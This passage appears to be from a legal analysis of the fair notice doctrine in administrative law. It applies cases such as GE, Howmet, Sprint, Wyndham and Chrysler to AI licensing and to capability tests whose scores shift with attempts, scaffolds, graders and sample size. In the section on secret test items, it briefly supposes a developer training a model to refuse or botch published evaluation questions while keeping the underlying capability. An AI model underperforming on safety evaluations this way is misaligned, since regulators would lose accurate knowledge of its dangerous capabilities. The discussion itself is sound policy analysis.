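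Courts do not read "certainty" literally. If they did, nearly every penalty under an open-ended standard would fail, since no developer can be certain which risks are unreasonable. The D.C. Circuit later upheld the citation against SeaWorld under a duty about as broad as the release bans in the AI bills. In GE's case, the judges relied on the combination of unclear rules and policy statements, GE's reasonable reading of them, and EPA's own struggle to explain what its rules required. A developer that shows only that a phrase was unclear has made just the first part of that argument.

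The D.C. Circuit cancelled the fine and the finding of liability, and barred EPA from holding GE responsible "either financially or in future enforcement proceedings". The protection in future proceedings matters because regulators often punish repeat offenders more heavily. New York's new AI article, for example, triples the maximum penalty after a first violation. A developer that escaped a fine but kept the violation on its record would face the higher maximum in its next dispute.

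Four years earlier, the same court had left a company in that position in *Rollins Environmental Services (NJ) Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (1991), reported in the Environmental Law Reporter. Rollins had rinsed out a concrete basin that once held PCB waste. EPA's rule let a company reuse the rinsing solvent until it contained 50 parts per million of PCBs, and provided that the solvent "shall then be disposed of" as PCB waste. Rollins's solvent never reached that level, so the company burned it in an incinerator that EPA had approved for other hazardous waste. EPA argued that "then" meant when the rinsing was finished, whatever the PCB concentration.

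The majority thought the rule too unclear to support the $25,000 fine, but it let the violation stand because Rollins had not raised due process as a defense to liability. Judge Edwards disagreed, arguing that a company cannot violate a requirement it could not have known about, so an agency has to prove notice as part of proving the violation. GE raised the due process objection clearly, and the court set aside both the violation and the fine.

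Even the full remedy leaves the agency's interpretation in place for the future. An AI developer that won on this ground would owe nothing for releasing its model, but the agency could probably require the developer to meet the newly explained standard to keep the model in service.

### A checklist for AI developers

A developer can use the same kinds of evidence to work out whether it had notice, and an agency can use them to decide whether a penalty would hold up.

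| Where to look | Suggests the developer had notice | Suggests it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the condition and related rules | The most natural reading covers what the developer did | Another provision seems to allow it |
| Published guidance | An example close to the developer's case, available before it acted | General advice to take "reasonable steps", or a letter sent only to another company |
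| Past decisions | Published refusals that give the test results and the reasons | Conflicting outcomes, or outcomes without reasons |
| Direct warnings | A letter that states the requirement and tells the developer to meet it | A letter that mentions a requirement that "may" apply |
| Industry practice | Nearly every developer of similar models takes the precaution | Developers openly disagree about whether it is needed |
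| The developer's own questions | A written answer from an official who can speak for the agency | No answer, or different answers from different officials |

A direct warning can make up for unclear rules. The D.C. Circuit explained in GE's case that if an agency tells a company that a process requires a permit and the company goes ahead without one, the company had notice, as long as the agency's reading is permissible. Industry practice is usually weaker evidence of notice, because it shows what other companies consider prudent, which may not be what the agency requires.

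An important safety purpose does not excuse unclear text. The GE opinion describes *Gates & Fox v. OSHRC* (1986), which concerned a rule requiring emergency breathing equipment near the "advancing face" of a tunnel and in other areas where smoke or gas might trap workers. An inspector cited a contractor for having no equipment in an area far from the face. Antonin Scalia, then a D.C. Circuit judge, held that the contractor could reasonably have read the rule to cover only areas near the face. He did not decide whether the agency could apply its broader reading when it was not punishing anyone.

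Writing to the agency helps most when one office answers for the whole agency. In Rollins, EPA relied on a 1982 letter in which one of its lawyers gave a private attorney the strict reading of the rinsing rule. EPA had never published the letter or sent it to Rollins. Its counsel suggested that Rollins would have received the same advice if it had asked, but admitted that another official might have advised the opposite. An internal report had found that EPA's offices were giving conflicting guidance, and its general counsel thought the rule could be read either way. The Environmental Law Reporter text shows that the court refused to let a serious penalty depend on which official happened to reply.

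A developer that asks the agency a question also risks getting a stricter answer than it hoped for. That answer is a direct warning, so the developer can no longer argue that it had no notice. But a company about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run would have trouble explaining why it did not write to the agency first, especially if the agency had invited questions. Asking early is usually better because the developer can still change the project.

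### The manual that Howmet should have read

Agencies can give notice with little effort, as in the D.C. Circuit's *Howmet Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2010). Howmet made metal castings for aircraft and industrial turbines, and cleaned them with liquid potassium hydroxide until the liquid was too dirty to work. In 1999 and 2000 it sent some of the used liquid to a fertilizer company, which added it to its fertilizer as a source of potassium. Howmet did not treat these shipments as hazardous waste, although the liquid was corrosive and EPA suspected it also contained chromium.

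EPA's hazardous waste rules applied if the liquid was "spent", meaning contamination had left it unable to serve "the purpose for which it was produced" without processing. Howmet argued that manufacturers produce potassium hydroxide for many purposes, including fertilizer, so the liquid was still serving one of them. EPA thought the purpose depended on the buyer's first use, which here was cleaning metal, and fined Howmet $309,091.

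The majority found the phrase ambiguous and accepted EPA's reading. Even if the regulation alone did not give fair notice of that reading, a 1986 guidance manual did. Under the manual, a product's purpose included only uses similar to the original use of the particular batch. For example, used metal-plating baths would become spent if someone used them for anything but plating. EPA had announced the manual in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of official notices, thirteen years before Howmet's first shipment.

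An agency can use a guidance manual to tell companies how it reads a regulation, even though the manual does not have a regulation's legal force. An AI licensing agency could therefore give notice of its risk threshold without writing a new regulation each time models improved. Its guidance would have to be as specific as EPA's manual, which showed Howmet which comparison to make and included an example that a chemist could apply to fertilizer. If a manual only advised developers to keep risks "acceptably low", they would know no more about the threshold than before.

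Judge Kavanaugh dissented because he thought EPA had in effect replaced the word "produced" with "first used", which no amount of deference could justify. Kilbert (2011), in *Comment*, a note in a Harvard law journal, instead criticized the majority for deferring to EPA without checking whether the agency's reading fit the limits Congress had set. Under Kavanaugh's approach, Howmet would have won without the court needing to discuss notice, and that approach has since become more influential.

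### The location data fines

Wireless carriers learn roughly where a phone is each time it connects to a cell tower. For years, Sprint and T-Mobile sold that information to two companies that resold it to others, such as roadside assistance services. The carriers' contracts required buyers to get customers' consent, but the carriers did not check that they had. One buyer, Securus, let police officers look up phones if they uploaded a warrant or similar document. A Missouri sheriff's deputy got access by uploading documents such as his car insurance policy. After the *New York Times* exposed this in May 2018, both carriers cut Securus off but kept selling data to others.

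In *Sprint Corporation v. FCC* (2025), the D.C. Circuit upheld FCC fines of about $80 million against T-Mobile and about $12 million against Sprint. The Communications Act covers information about the "location" of a telecommunications service, which the carriers thought meant a phone's location during a call. The FCC published guidance in 2013, and its examples of protected location data all involved calls or similar events. The carriers argued that they lacked fair notice because nobody could have known that the law also protected the location of an idle phone.

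The court disagreed because it thought the FCC's reading was the best reading of the statute. It wrote that it had never applied the fair notice doctrine "where the agency's interpretation is the most natural one". The FCC had made clear that its 2013 examples were not a complete list. The judges added that an agency does not have to announce every application of a law in advance, and that someone always has to be first. They recognized exceptions for an agency that abruptly reverses its policy, and for one that contradicts its earlier reading of a nearly identical rule, as the FCC had in the *Trinity* case.

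The absence of an earlier case is therefore a weak defense for AI developers. If a condition forbids releasing a model that "provides substantial help with building a biological weapon", the first developer an agency penalizes cannot object that the agency never named the pathogen involved. Incomplete guidance is also a weak defense if the agency says its examples are not exhaustive.

The court's rule in *Sprint* is easy to apply, but it shifts the inquiry somewhat from what a company could have found out, which the judges considered in GE's case, to what the words best mean. A careful company will usually reach the best reading, so the two approaches mostly agree. They can give different results when informed people disagree about the best reading, and one of the FCC's five commissioners, Brendan Carr, had sided with the carriers on what the law protected. The D.C. Circuit noted his dissent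 when describing the FCC's decision but did not discuss it in connection with notice.

The FCC rules in the case also required carriers to take "reasonable measures" to prevent unauthorized access to protected data, a requirement that looks more like an AI license condition. The FCC found that relying on contracts without checking whether they were followed amounted to an honor system. The court reviewed this finding deferentially, for arbitrariness, and upheld it, but it did not discuss whether the carriers had notice of what "reasonable measures" required.

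The carriers would have had a weak argument on the facts, because the FCC did not start counting penalties until thirty days after the Securus story. By then, both knew that their safeguards had failed. An AI agency could copy this approach by penalizing developers only for what they do after learning that users have defeated a safeguard. Such a penalty would be far easier to defend than one for the original release, because the developer would have known from its own experience what was wrong.

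The D.C. Circuit refused to rehear the case in January 2026. On June 4, in *Federal Communications Commission, et al. v. AT&T, Inc* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed a Fifth Circuit decision in favor of AT&T, which the FCC had fined for similar conduct. The Record reports that the justices voted 8 to 1 and found no violation of the companies' right to a jury trial. They reasoned that the FCC's orders had not required the carriers to pay, according to an Associated Press story in the San Mateo Daily Journal.

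Sprint and T-Mobile, which had already paid, ask the Supreme Court in their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) to send their case back to the D.C. Circuit in light of the AT&T decision, or else decide which location data the law protects and how the FCC may count violations. Neenan's *FCC to Supreme Court* (2026) reports that the government opposed the request. As of November 30, the U.S. Supreme Court's public docket for the case, *No. 25-1422* (2026), showed that the justices were due to consider the petition on December 4.

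The carriers did not ask the Supreme Court to review the notice ruling, so it remains the law in the D.C. Circuit for now. But that ruling depends on the D.C. Circuit's view that the FCC had the best reading of the statute. If the justices took up the location question and rejected that reading, the notice ruling would lose its basis, although the carriers would no longer need their notice argument.

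### When a court reads the statute itself

The release bans in SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act left judges to interpret "unreasonable risk" without an agency interpretation to start from. A similar issue arose when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued the hotel company Wyndham in federal court, after hackers broke into its computer systems three times in 2008 and 2009. The FTC alleged that Wyndham's poor security was an "unfair" business practice. Wyndham replied that the FTC had never explained with ascertainable certainty which security measures it expected.

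In *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), the Third Circuit held that Wyndham was not entitled to the level of notice the GE test requires. As Inside Privacy, a law firm blog, explains, the court confined that test to cases in which an agency has issued a rule, decision or other document that deserves a judge's deference. The FTC had issued no such document on data security, so the judges had to interpret the statute themselves, as they would in any civil case. Wyndham therefore needed notice only of what the statute meant, and it had that notice if it could reasonably foresee that a court might apply the statute to its conduct.

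The statute gave some guidance by defining an unfair practice as one that causes substantial injury, where consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury and other benefits do not outweigh it. According to JD Supra, the court acknowledged that weighing injury against benefits leaves hard cases, but said a company is not entitled to enough precision to "eliminate all close calls". This test resembles the negligence formula that a court might use to interpret "unreasonable risk". A developer sued under one of the state bills would therefore probably have had to show that it could not have foreseen a court finding the risk unreasonable. That would be hard to show if the developer had skipped an inexpensive safeguard against a known danger.

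*Wyndham* seems to reward an agency for not issuing detailed rules. If the FTC had issued detailed security rules and then interpreted them, it would have had to meet the GE test, but because it had issued none, a looser test applied. The drawback for the agency is that it gets no deference and has to persuade a judge that its view of the statute is right. Companies may still be worse off, because a hotel chain wants to know which security measures to buy before it is hacked, not several years later when a judge rules.

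The Third and D.C. Circuits are closer on fair notice than their language suggests. TeachPrivacy quotes the Third Circuit's view that a civil law about business fails to give notice only when it is so vague as to be "no rule or standard at all". In *Sprint*, the D.C. Circuit wrote that a statute is too vague only if it specifies no standard of conduct. Both courts thus require little notice when judges interpret a statute themselves. They differ mainly in how they assess a company's claim of surprise. The Third Circuit looks at whether the agency wants deference, while the D.C. Circuit in *Sprint* looked at whether the agency's reading was the natural one.

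Companies that face similar penalties can end up in different courts. AT&T challenged its location data fine in the Fifth Circuit, which accepted its jury trial argument, while T-Mobile made a similar argument in the D.C. Circuit and lost. The Supreme Court has since resolved that disagreement but has not said how broadly the ascertainable certainty test applies.

### What changes when courts defer less

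The GE test developed to offset judicial deference to agencies. The court accepted an EPA interpretation that few readers would have guessed, but protected GE from punishment under it. Two Supreme Court decisions have since reduced that deference.

The first, *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), was about agencies' readings of their own regulations. The Congressional Research Service's *Kisor v. Wilkie* explains that courts had deferred even to readings that appeared only in informal memos. The U.S. Supreme Court kept this kind of deference but limited it. A judge must first try to interpret the regulation using its text, structure, history and purpose, and may defer only if real ambiguity remains. The agency's reading must also be its official position, draw on its expertise, and reflect fair and considered judgment. This rules out arguments invented for a lawsuit and new readings that would cause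 "unfair surprise". Faegre Drinker (2019) notes that courts give a reading that fails these tests only as much weight as its reasoning is persuasive.

GE would probably do better under these rules than it did in 1995. EPA's regional offices had disagreed, the agency's theory had changed, and it produced part of its explanation during the appeal. A court today might well refuse to defer, decide that the regulations allowed distillation, and let GE continue distilling. Howmet would have a harder time arguing against deference, because EPA had stated its official view in 1986 and kept to it. But Howmet might persuade a court to adopt Kavanaugh's reading before the court reached the question of deference.

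The second decision, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), concerned statutes. It ended the forty-year-old *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. An agency regulating AI that claimed its licensing law imposed an unexpected duty would now have to convince a court that the law does so.

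Developers therefore face fewer surprising interpretations, but they may have a weaker notice defense against the interpretations that courts uphold. A developer wins outright if it persuades the court that the agency misread the law. If the court decides that the agency's reading is best, the government will quote *Sprint* and argue that the developer should have reached the same conclusion. GE won because the court considered EPA's reading permissible but far from obvious. Fewer cases will fit that description when judges pick the best reading themselves.

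The defense should not disappear completely. Judges can agree on the best reading of a complicated rule after extensive briefing and still recognize that a company could reasonably have read it differently. *Sprint* leaves room for this because the court referred to the "most natural" reading and called the FCC's interpretation straightforward. An interpretation that wins narrowly over a reasonable dissent does not fit those descriptions well. A fair rule would let the agency enforce such an interpretation from then on but not punish earlier conduct, as happened in the GE case.

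Courts may also defer to agencies more on open-ended conditions than these decisions suggest. The Supreme Court recognized in *Loper Bright* that Congress sometimes gives an agency flexibility by using words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". If a licensing statute let an agency refuse any model that posed an "unreasonable risk", a court might decide for itself whether the phrase allowed the agency to weigh benefits, but let the agency decide how much risk was too much. The court would then review that decision only for arbitrariness, as judges did with the FCC's finding on "reasonable measures".

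The Communications Act capped the penalty for a single violation at about $2 million, so the maximum fine depended on how the FCC counted violations. The carriers thought each had committed at most one violation, by continuing its program, but the FCC counted a separate violation for every company that still had access, 73 for T-Mobile and 11 for Sprint. The D.C. Circuit found this reasonable. In their petition, Sprint and T-Mobile call the ruling *Chevron* deference in all but name. The court, however, had found that the carriers did not properly develop their argument that the statute forbade this method of counting. Even so, an AI developer could face the same problem if an agency counted each business customer of an unsafe model as a separate violation.

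The reasoning behind the GE test applies as strongly to such discretionary choices as to interpretations. A developer cannot guess an undisclosed risk threshold, just as GE could not guess that EPA objected to distillation, and in both cases the court accepts the agency's choice even though the court might have chosen differently. *Sprint* makes this argument harder to win because the court reviewed the finding on reasonable measures without mentioning notice, but the court did not reject the argument. A developer would need to show that the agency had applied a specific threshold, such as a test score, that nobody could derive from the statute.

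An agency can avoid this dispute by putting the threshold in writing. Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Reaffirms that Deference Is Due to Agency Regulatory Interpretations—Sometimes* predicted after *Kisor* that courts might tell agencies to issue new rules instead of stretching vague old ones. Courts would have more reason to respect a new rule, and developers could read it before they acted.

### Constitutional rule or administrative rule

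Courts have not settled whether the notice requirement is constitutional or, as Judge Edwards thought, only a principle of administrative law. In *Sprint*, the D.C. Circuit traced it to the due process clause of the Fifth Amendment.

If the fair notice rule is constitutional, it binds state as well as federal regulators, and Congress cannot repeal it. If it is only administrative, Congress could, within constitutional limits, tell a licensing agency to penalize developers under interpretations the agency had not yet announced. The constitutional version may also be less demanding. The Due Process Clause also supports the lenient vagueness test for business regulation, and it would be odd if the clause required near certainty from an agency's rules but very little clarity from a statute. In 1995, courts' deference to agencies explained that difference, but it will explain less of it as courts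 defer less.

The legal source of the notice requirement also affects who has the burden of proof. An administrative law judge ruled against Howmet partly because it had not proved a lack of notice. Under Edwards's view, the agency would have had to prove that the company had notice. Since most judges have not adopted that view, a developer should collect its evidence early and object under both the Constitution and administrative law in its first response to the agency. Rollins had argued throughout that it could not have known what EPA wanted, but the violation stayed on its record because the company did not use the words "due process".

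## When a license depends on test results

An agency that wants to define "unreasonable risk" will probably turn to capability evaluations. It might, for example, revoke the license of any model that solves more than half of a set of tasks drawn from weapons work. Even with a fixed threshold, a developer can't predict the result without knowing how the agency will run the test, because the set-up affects the score. The D.C. Circuit addressed the same problem in a seat belt case, *United States of America v. Chrysler Corporation* (1998), in an opinion by Chief Judge Edwards.

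### Where to put the metal block

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 210 governs the anchorages that attach seat belts to a car. In the test, the force on the belt rises to 3,000 pounds over thirty seconds, and the anchorage must then hold for another ten seconds. Testers apply the force through an L-shaped metal block that represents a human pelvis, but the standard does not specify where on the seat the block goes.

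Chrysler tested the designs of its 1995 Cirrus and Stratus with the block against the seat back, and certified that the cars complied. In July 1995 a laboratory working for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes and enforces the standards, tested a Cirrus with the block several inches forward. It placed the block there to keep the buckles and webbing from breaking, although the standard would have let it replace the webbing with wire rope. One rear anchorage failed after about 24 seconds, at 2,829 pounds. Chrysler repeated the test with the block forward and got similar results, but argued that its own method was just as valid. NHTSA ordered a recall of about 91,000 cars, Chrysler refused, and the agency sued.

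NHTSA's lawyer Kenneth Weinstein had made the agency's case in a letter to Chrysler, *Compliance of MY 1995 Cirrus/Stratus with Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard* (1995). He conceded that neither the standard nor the agency's laboratory procedure gave a distance between the block and the seat back. But in 1991 NHTSA had announced that it would presume a car must pass at every setting of any test condition a standard does not specify. He also argued that no passenger could sit where Chrysler put the block, while the laboratory's position roughly matched that of a small woman.

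The district court found that a careful manufacturer could not have identified the requirement with ascertainable certainty. It ordered the recall anyway because it thought a recall did not require notice. The D.C. Circuit agreed with the finding but reversed the order.

The 1991 announcement was too general and did not discuss the block. By the time of the lawsuit, NHTSA held that a car had to pass with the block anywhere from 2 to 6.5 inches from the seat back, a range that fits people from an average six-year-old to a very large man. The agency had borrowed that range from a different standard, and Standard 210 did not refer to it. NHTSA's own diagram of a typical test showed the block against the seat back. Even the government's laboratory had matched only the belt length in the borrowed range, not the height or angle. Edwards wrote that Chrysler might have satisfied the agency with "extraordinary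 intuition or with the aid of a psychic".

The evidence about past practice was less one-sided than the opinion suggests. The court noted that NHTSA had itself tested cars with the block against the seat back. According to Weinstein, the block was in that position in only one of the 21 recent tests whose photographs or films showed its placement, and Chrysler had received reports on two tests of its own vehicles with the block away from the seat. NHTSA still lost, so an agency should not count on companies to work out its test set-up from old test reports.

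### Why a recall required notice

NHTSA argued that the notice rule covered only penalties and other punitive actions. The appeals court saw no real difference between "violating" a standard and "not complying" with one. It added that a recall is expensive and therefore takes a company's property just as a fine does. Edwards had earlier treated fair notice as a principle of administrative law, but here he also relied on the due process clause and the vehicle safety statute, which excused manufacturers that had used reasonable care. The government had also sought money penalties, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *United States v. Chrysler Corp* (1998) granted one because Chrysler had not notified owners, but the appeals court's reasoning about notice did not depend on any fine.

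An order to withdraw an AI model from the market would cost its developer at least as much as many recalls, so *Chrysler* should apply when an agency revokes a license over a failed test. It applies less clearly to a first application, since a refusal on the merits is usually not a sanction. But a refusal based only on a failed test would be closer to *Chrysler* than one based on an overall judgment about risk, since the agency would in effect be finding noncompliance.

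The court limited its ruling to cases with no safety defect at issue. NHTSA may also recall a car because it is dangerous, whether or not it meets every standard, but the agency never claimed that these cars were dangerous. If a statute gave an AI agency a similar power, the agency could act against a model that had helped someone plan an attack, even if the agency had never explained its test. It would have to prove the danger with evidence other than a failed test.

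In a law review comment on *Chrysler*, Ringgenberg (1999) described another, longstanding line of D.C. Circuit decisions that let agencies apply new interpretations to past conduct when the public interest was important enough. An AI regulator would cite those decisions, given the harms it is supposed to prevent. But NHTSA lost in *Chrysler* even though Standard 210 also exists to save lives.

### How far AI test scores move

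An AI agency makes several choices similar to choosing where to put the block. It picks the tasks, the number of attempts, the model's tools, the model version, the grader and the pass mark. Recent studies have measured how much most of these choices affect results, although mainly on tests of coding, mathematics and general office work. The effects on weapons tests could be larger or smaller.

Whether a model passes a test can depend on how many attempts the agency allows and how it counts them. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran open coding models ten times per configuration on the same 500 programming tasks, for 60,000 runs in total. The score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points with the same settings. The counting rule changed the score much more. One model solved 34.4 percent of the tasks on a single attempt, 52.9 percent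 at least once in five attempts, and 15.5 percent on all five. If a license capped the score at 50 percent, that model would pass with one attempt but fail if the agency allowed five and counted any success.

An agency can also let a model revise its answer or work for longer. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute tested six leading models on five benchmarks for *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). Repeated submissions raised scores by 6 to 17 points, depending on the benchmark. Larger budgets of tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes, added about 12 points on a test of expert knowledge and on one of advanced mathematics, though the mathematics result is based on only 12 problems. The extra tokens added almost nothing on a coding test and a medical test. In a separate set of cybersecurity challenges, all ten models were still improving at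 the largest budget, 50 million tokens per attempt. An agency therefore has to choose a budget and can't simply promise to test until the score levels off.

A scaffold is the software that gives a model tools and organizes its work into steps. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds across five models on questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, changing only the scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 points. That figure excludes runs affected by a software defect, and counting those runs as wrong answers reduces it to 14 points. GPT-5.5's score changed by only 6 points. One scaffold also came with a different set of tools, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of how the work was organized.

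Changing the scaffold sometimes has little effect on scores, but it can affect competing models differently. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) compared three scaffolds on 642 coding tasks. Two of the three models' scores barely changed, while the third model lost 5.8 to 7.5 points with one scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how consistently different scaffolds ranked the same models, on a scale where low values mean that the rankings disagree. The estimates ranged from 0.15 on a web-browsing test to 0.85 on another benchmark. A developer that doesn't know the agency's scaffold therefore can't correct its own score by a standard amount, and the agency's choice of scaffold could decide which of two rivals keeps its license.

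A developer needs to know which version of a model a license test covers, because versions of the same model can score very differently. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss model, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make it as dangerous as they could. On one biology test, the ordinary version scored 0.0 because it refused to answer. After further training that rewarded it for complying and gave it practice in biology, it scored above the human expert baseline, though it still fell short of experts on a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols. Either version could be the right one to test. A model that runs only on the company's servers might reasonably be tested with its refusals in place, but anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public.

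A model's test score can depend on how the grading program treats unclear answers. Hasan and Lwowski (2026), in *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, kept the answers of five small open models fixed and changed only how a program scored answers that did not clearly pick an option. One question asked whether an industrial part was defective, and a model replied "The object is a nail." The benchmark's official program matched this to the option with the most similar spelling, "Yes", and marked it correct. On 1,670 questions of this kind, one model scored 65.6 percent under that program and 44.4 percent when unclear answers counted as wrong. The three models that answered in the required format got the same score under both methods, so a developer that knew the format could avoid the problem.

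Weapons tests are more likely to need long written answers, which another AI model may grade. *Benchmark Factory* (2026) reports that when AI graders judged the same work twice, up to one verdict in six changed. Most of these changes cancelled out in the total score. Switching to a grader from another company's model family did shift overall scores, so an agency that changes its grader also has to recalibrate its pass mark.

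**Tasks.** In the same work, differences between tasks accounted for 65 to 73 percent of the variation in scores. A developer that doesn't know how hard the tasks are can learn little from a pass mark of 50 percent. An agency could turn a failure into a pass by adding harder tasks, without changing the published pass mark.

Vehicle safety law addresses part of this problem by requiring NHTSA's standards to be objective. Weinstein quotes a 1972 appeals court decision that defined an objective test as one that gives identical results when the conditions are exactly duplicated, and that relies on instrument readings instead of human opinions. Many AI tests would not meet that definition, since scores vary between identical runs. An AI statute need not adopt the definition, and meeting it would not guarantee fair notice. Chrysler reproduced the laboratory's result, but it had not known beforehand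 which conditions to reproduce.

### Forty tasks and a 50 percent limit

Some of the movement in a score is only luck in which tasks the agency happened to pick. Suppose an agency revokes a license if a model solves more than 50 percent of 40 tasks. For a model that can solve half of all tasks of that kind, the standard error of its score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.079, or about 8 percentage points.

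A 95 percent margin of error is roughly twice the standard error, or about 15 percentage points either way. If one developer's model solves 17 tasks (42.5 percent) and another's solves 22 (55 percent), the first keeps its license and the second loses it, though the two models may be equally capable. Even if the first model's true success rate were exactly 42.5 percent, it would score too high to keep its license in about one test run in eight.

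Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this textbook formula usually makes error bars too narrow on small tests. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which gives a range of about 29 to 58 percent for the first model and 40 to 69 percent for the second. Both ranges include 50 percent. To cut the margin of error to 5 points, the agency would need almost 400 tasks, which could be very expensive if experts have to write and check each one.

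Small samples also make it hard to tell whether a score changed because of the test set-up or by chance. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold shifted one model's score by 27 points on 15 customer service tasks, but ordinary variation between runs could be as large as 13 points.

Sampling error does not by itself deprive a developer of notice. If the agency announces that it will count one run on 40 tasks and revoke the license at 21 successes, the developer knows the rule, just as a driver knows a speed limit that police enforce with an imperfect radar gun. The developer may object that the result is unreliable or the decision arbitrary, but those objections are not about notice. Notice becomes a problem if the agency has not explained how it treats the margin of error. With the same published limit of 50 percent, an agency would reject both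 models in the example if it had to be confident that a model was below the limit before licensing it, and neither if it had to be confident that a model was above the limit before rejecting it.

### What the agency has to disclose

In *Chrysler*, the position of the block mattered because NHTSA had chosen it and it changed the outcome. By that reasoning, an AI agency should disclose beforehand each choice that could plausibly change whether a model passes. *Chrysler* does not require an agency to describe every detail of a test.

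| Choice | What the developer needs to know |
|---|---|
| Tasks | The skills they cover, their difficulty and some samples |
| Attempts | How many the model gets, and whether a single success counts |
| Tools and computing | The scaffold, the tools and the token budget |
| Version tested | Whether the agency removes refusals or retrains the model first, and within what limits |
| Grading | Who or what grades the answers, the required format and the treatment of unclear answers |
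| Pass mark | The number, and how the agency allows for sampling error |

An agency might try to avoid these problems by requiring a model to stay below the limit under any conditions. NHTSA took that approach in a 1991 announcement, which failed partly because it appeared outside the standard and dealt with seat belt adjustments. Putting the requirement in the license condition itself would give better notice, but compliance would be nearly impossible to check, because scores can keep rising with more attempts and more computing, and no developer can try every combination. A worst-case test with stated limits, such as 50 million tokens and a fixed retraining budget, would let the agency be strict and still give the developer a test it could run.

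When a test leaves details unspecified, developers cannot yet look to common practice to fill them in. NIST, the federal standards agency, wrote that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge" when it requested comments on its draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The practices it proposed are also voluntary.

### Secret test items

The main objection to disclosure is that it would ruin the test. Developers could train their models on the published questions, as Wallace and colleagues did with public biology datasets to raise their model's scores. A license applicant would want a lower score, and could train its model to refuse or botch the published questions without removing the underlying knowledge. The gpt-oss score of 0.0 shows that a model can score very low despite substantial capability. Some test items are also dangerous to publish.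 A list of the steps where weapons projects usually go wrong, with correct answers, would help the people the license is meant to stop.

This is a good reason to keep the questions and answers secret, but not the set-up. Knowing that a model gets five attempts and a web browser does not help anyone grow a pathogen, and it helps a developer cheat only slightly. Some parts of the method are harder to classify. A grader's instructions, for example, may contain the answers. Wallace and colleagues published only a high-level account of how they retrained their model because a full one could have guided attackers.

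An agency could publish the method and the pass mark but hold back the test items. Test designers already do this. The benchmark that Starace used has public answers for its practice questions and secret ones for its final test. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that the federal government has also begun to run tests on hidden data, although that program started with image analysis instead of dangerous capabilities. This approach would probably satisfy *Chrysler*, in which Standard 210 lacked a test condition, because the agency would still publish its method. A driving examiner can likewise publish the scoring rules and keep the route secret. But the hidden items would have to match the published description. If the agency described a test of laboratory troubleshooting and then asked about drone navigation, the developer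 could fairly claim that it had no notice.

Hidden questions make errors harder to find. Chrysler could repeat the government's test and show that the block's position explained the failure, but a developer that never sees the questions could not discover that a grader had misread its model's answers. The agency could let an independent expert review the answers and scores under a confidentiality agreement. *Chrysler* does not require such a review, but having one would make a revocation easier to defend.

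Alternatively, the agency could give each developer its full protocol in confidence. This would also meet *Chrysler* for that developer, because a direct warning can supply the notice that a rule lacks. The developer would have to receive the protocol before the release being judged, and preferably before it trained the model. The license condition should refer to the protocol, since Edwards wrote that NHTSA had to put the borrowed range in Standard 210 or at least refer to it there. But confidential protocols do little to prevent arbitrary enforcement, because a company would not know whether a rival had faced a smaller token budget or a weaker scaffold. The same concern applies to the federal government's unpublished testing framework. If the protocols included the test questions, developers could also still train to the test.

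A retest alone would not satisfy *Chrysler*. If the developer loses its license because of the first failure, it loses the license before receiving notice. If the first failure has no consequences and the agency explains exactly how it ran the test, the explanation gives the developer notice for the second attempt. If the test conditions remain secret, the developer would still have to guess what they are when it retakes the test.

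Retests also make it more likely that a dangerous model will pass by luck. A model that can solve 55 percent of such tasks has about a 32 percent chance of scoring 50 percent or less on a set of 40. If the agency gives it a second set and accepts the lower score, the chance rises to about 53 percent. Pooling both results into one score on 80 tasks would avoid this problem and cut the margin of error to about 11 points.

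An agency could combine these measures by publishing the set-up and pass mark, keeping the items secret, sharing any hazardous details of the method in confidence, and pooling the results of a retest. A developer that failed the test would have had the information Chrysler lacked, and the agency could base a safe harbor on the same test. The agency would still have to update the tasks and graders as models improved, and each update could change which models pass.

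## When the agency changes what it requires

An AI agency can usually apply new safety criteria to unreleased models. It runs into legal trouble when it applies them to models already released, applications already filed, or licenses up for renewal. Suppose that last year an agency gave each model one attempt at each of a set of weapons-related tasks, and licensed models that solved no more than half. One developer's model solved 35 percent and got a one-year license. The agency has since learned that people who misuse models ask again when an answer fails. It now allows five attempts at each task and counts any success, and the same model solves 53 percent.

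If the agency refuses to renew the license, the developer's main argument will come from the change-in-position doctrine, a rule of administrative law that requires an agency to acknowledge and justify a change of policy and to consider whether anyone relied on the old one. If the agency instead fines the developer for last year's release, fair notice gives the developer a much stronger defense. The leading Supreme Court cases on these doctrines involve swearing and nudity on television, and dessert-flavored e-cigarettes.

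### Three broadcasts and a new policy

The television case was the Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2012). Federal law makes it a crime to broadcast indecent language, and the FCC enforces the ban against stations between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. The agency brought no indecency cases from 1978 to 1987. Even after it broadened its approach, it treated swear words as indecent only if a broadcaster used them deliberately and repeatedly.

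In 2001 the FCC published industry guidance on how it decided whether material was offensive enough to be indecent. It considered how graphic the material was, whether the material dwelt on or repeated sexual or excretory matters, and whether the broadcaster meant to titillate or shock. A passing reference weighed against a finding of indecency, and the guidance gave examples of broadcasts the FCC had excused because the references were brief.

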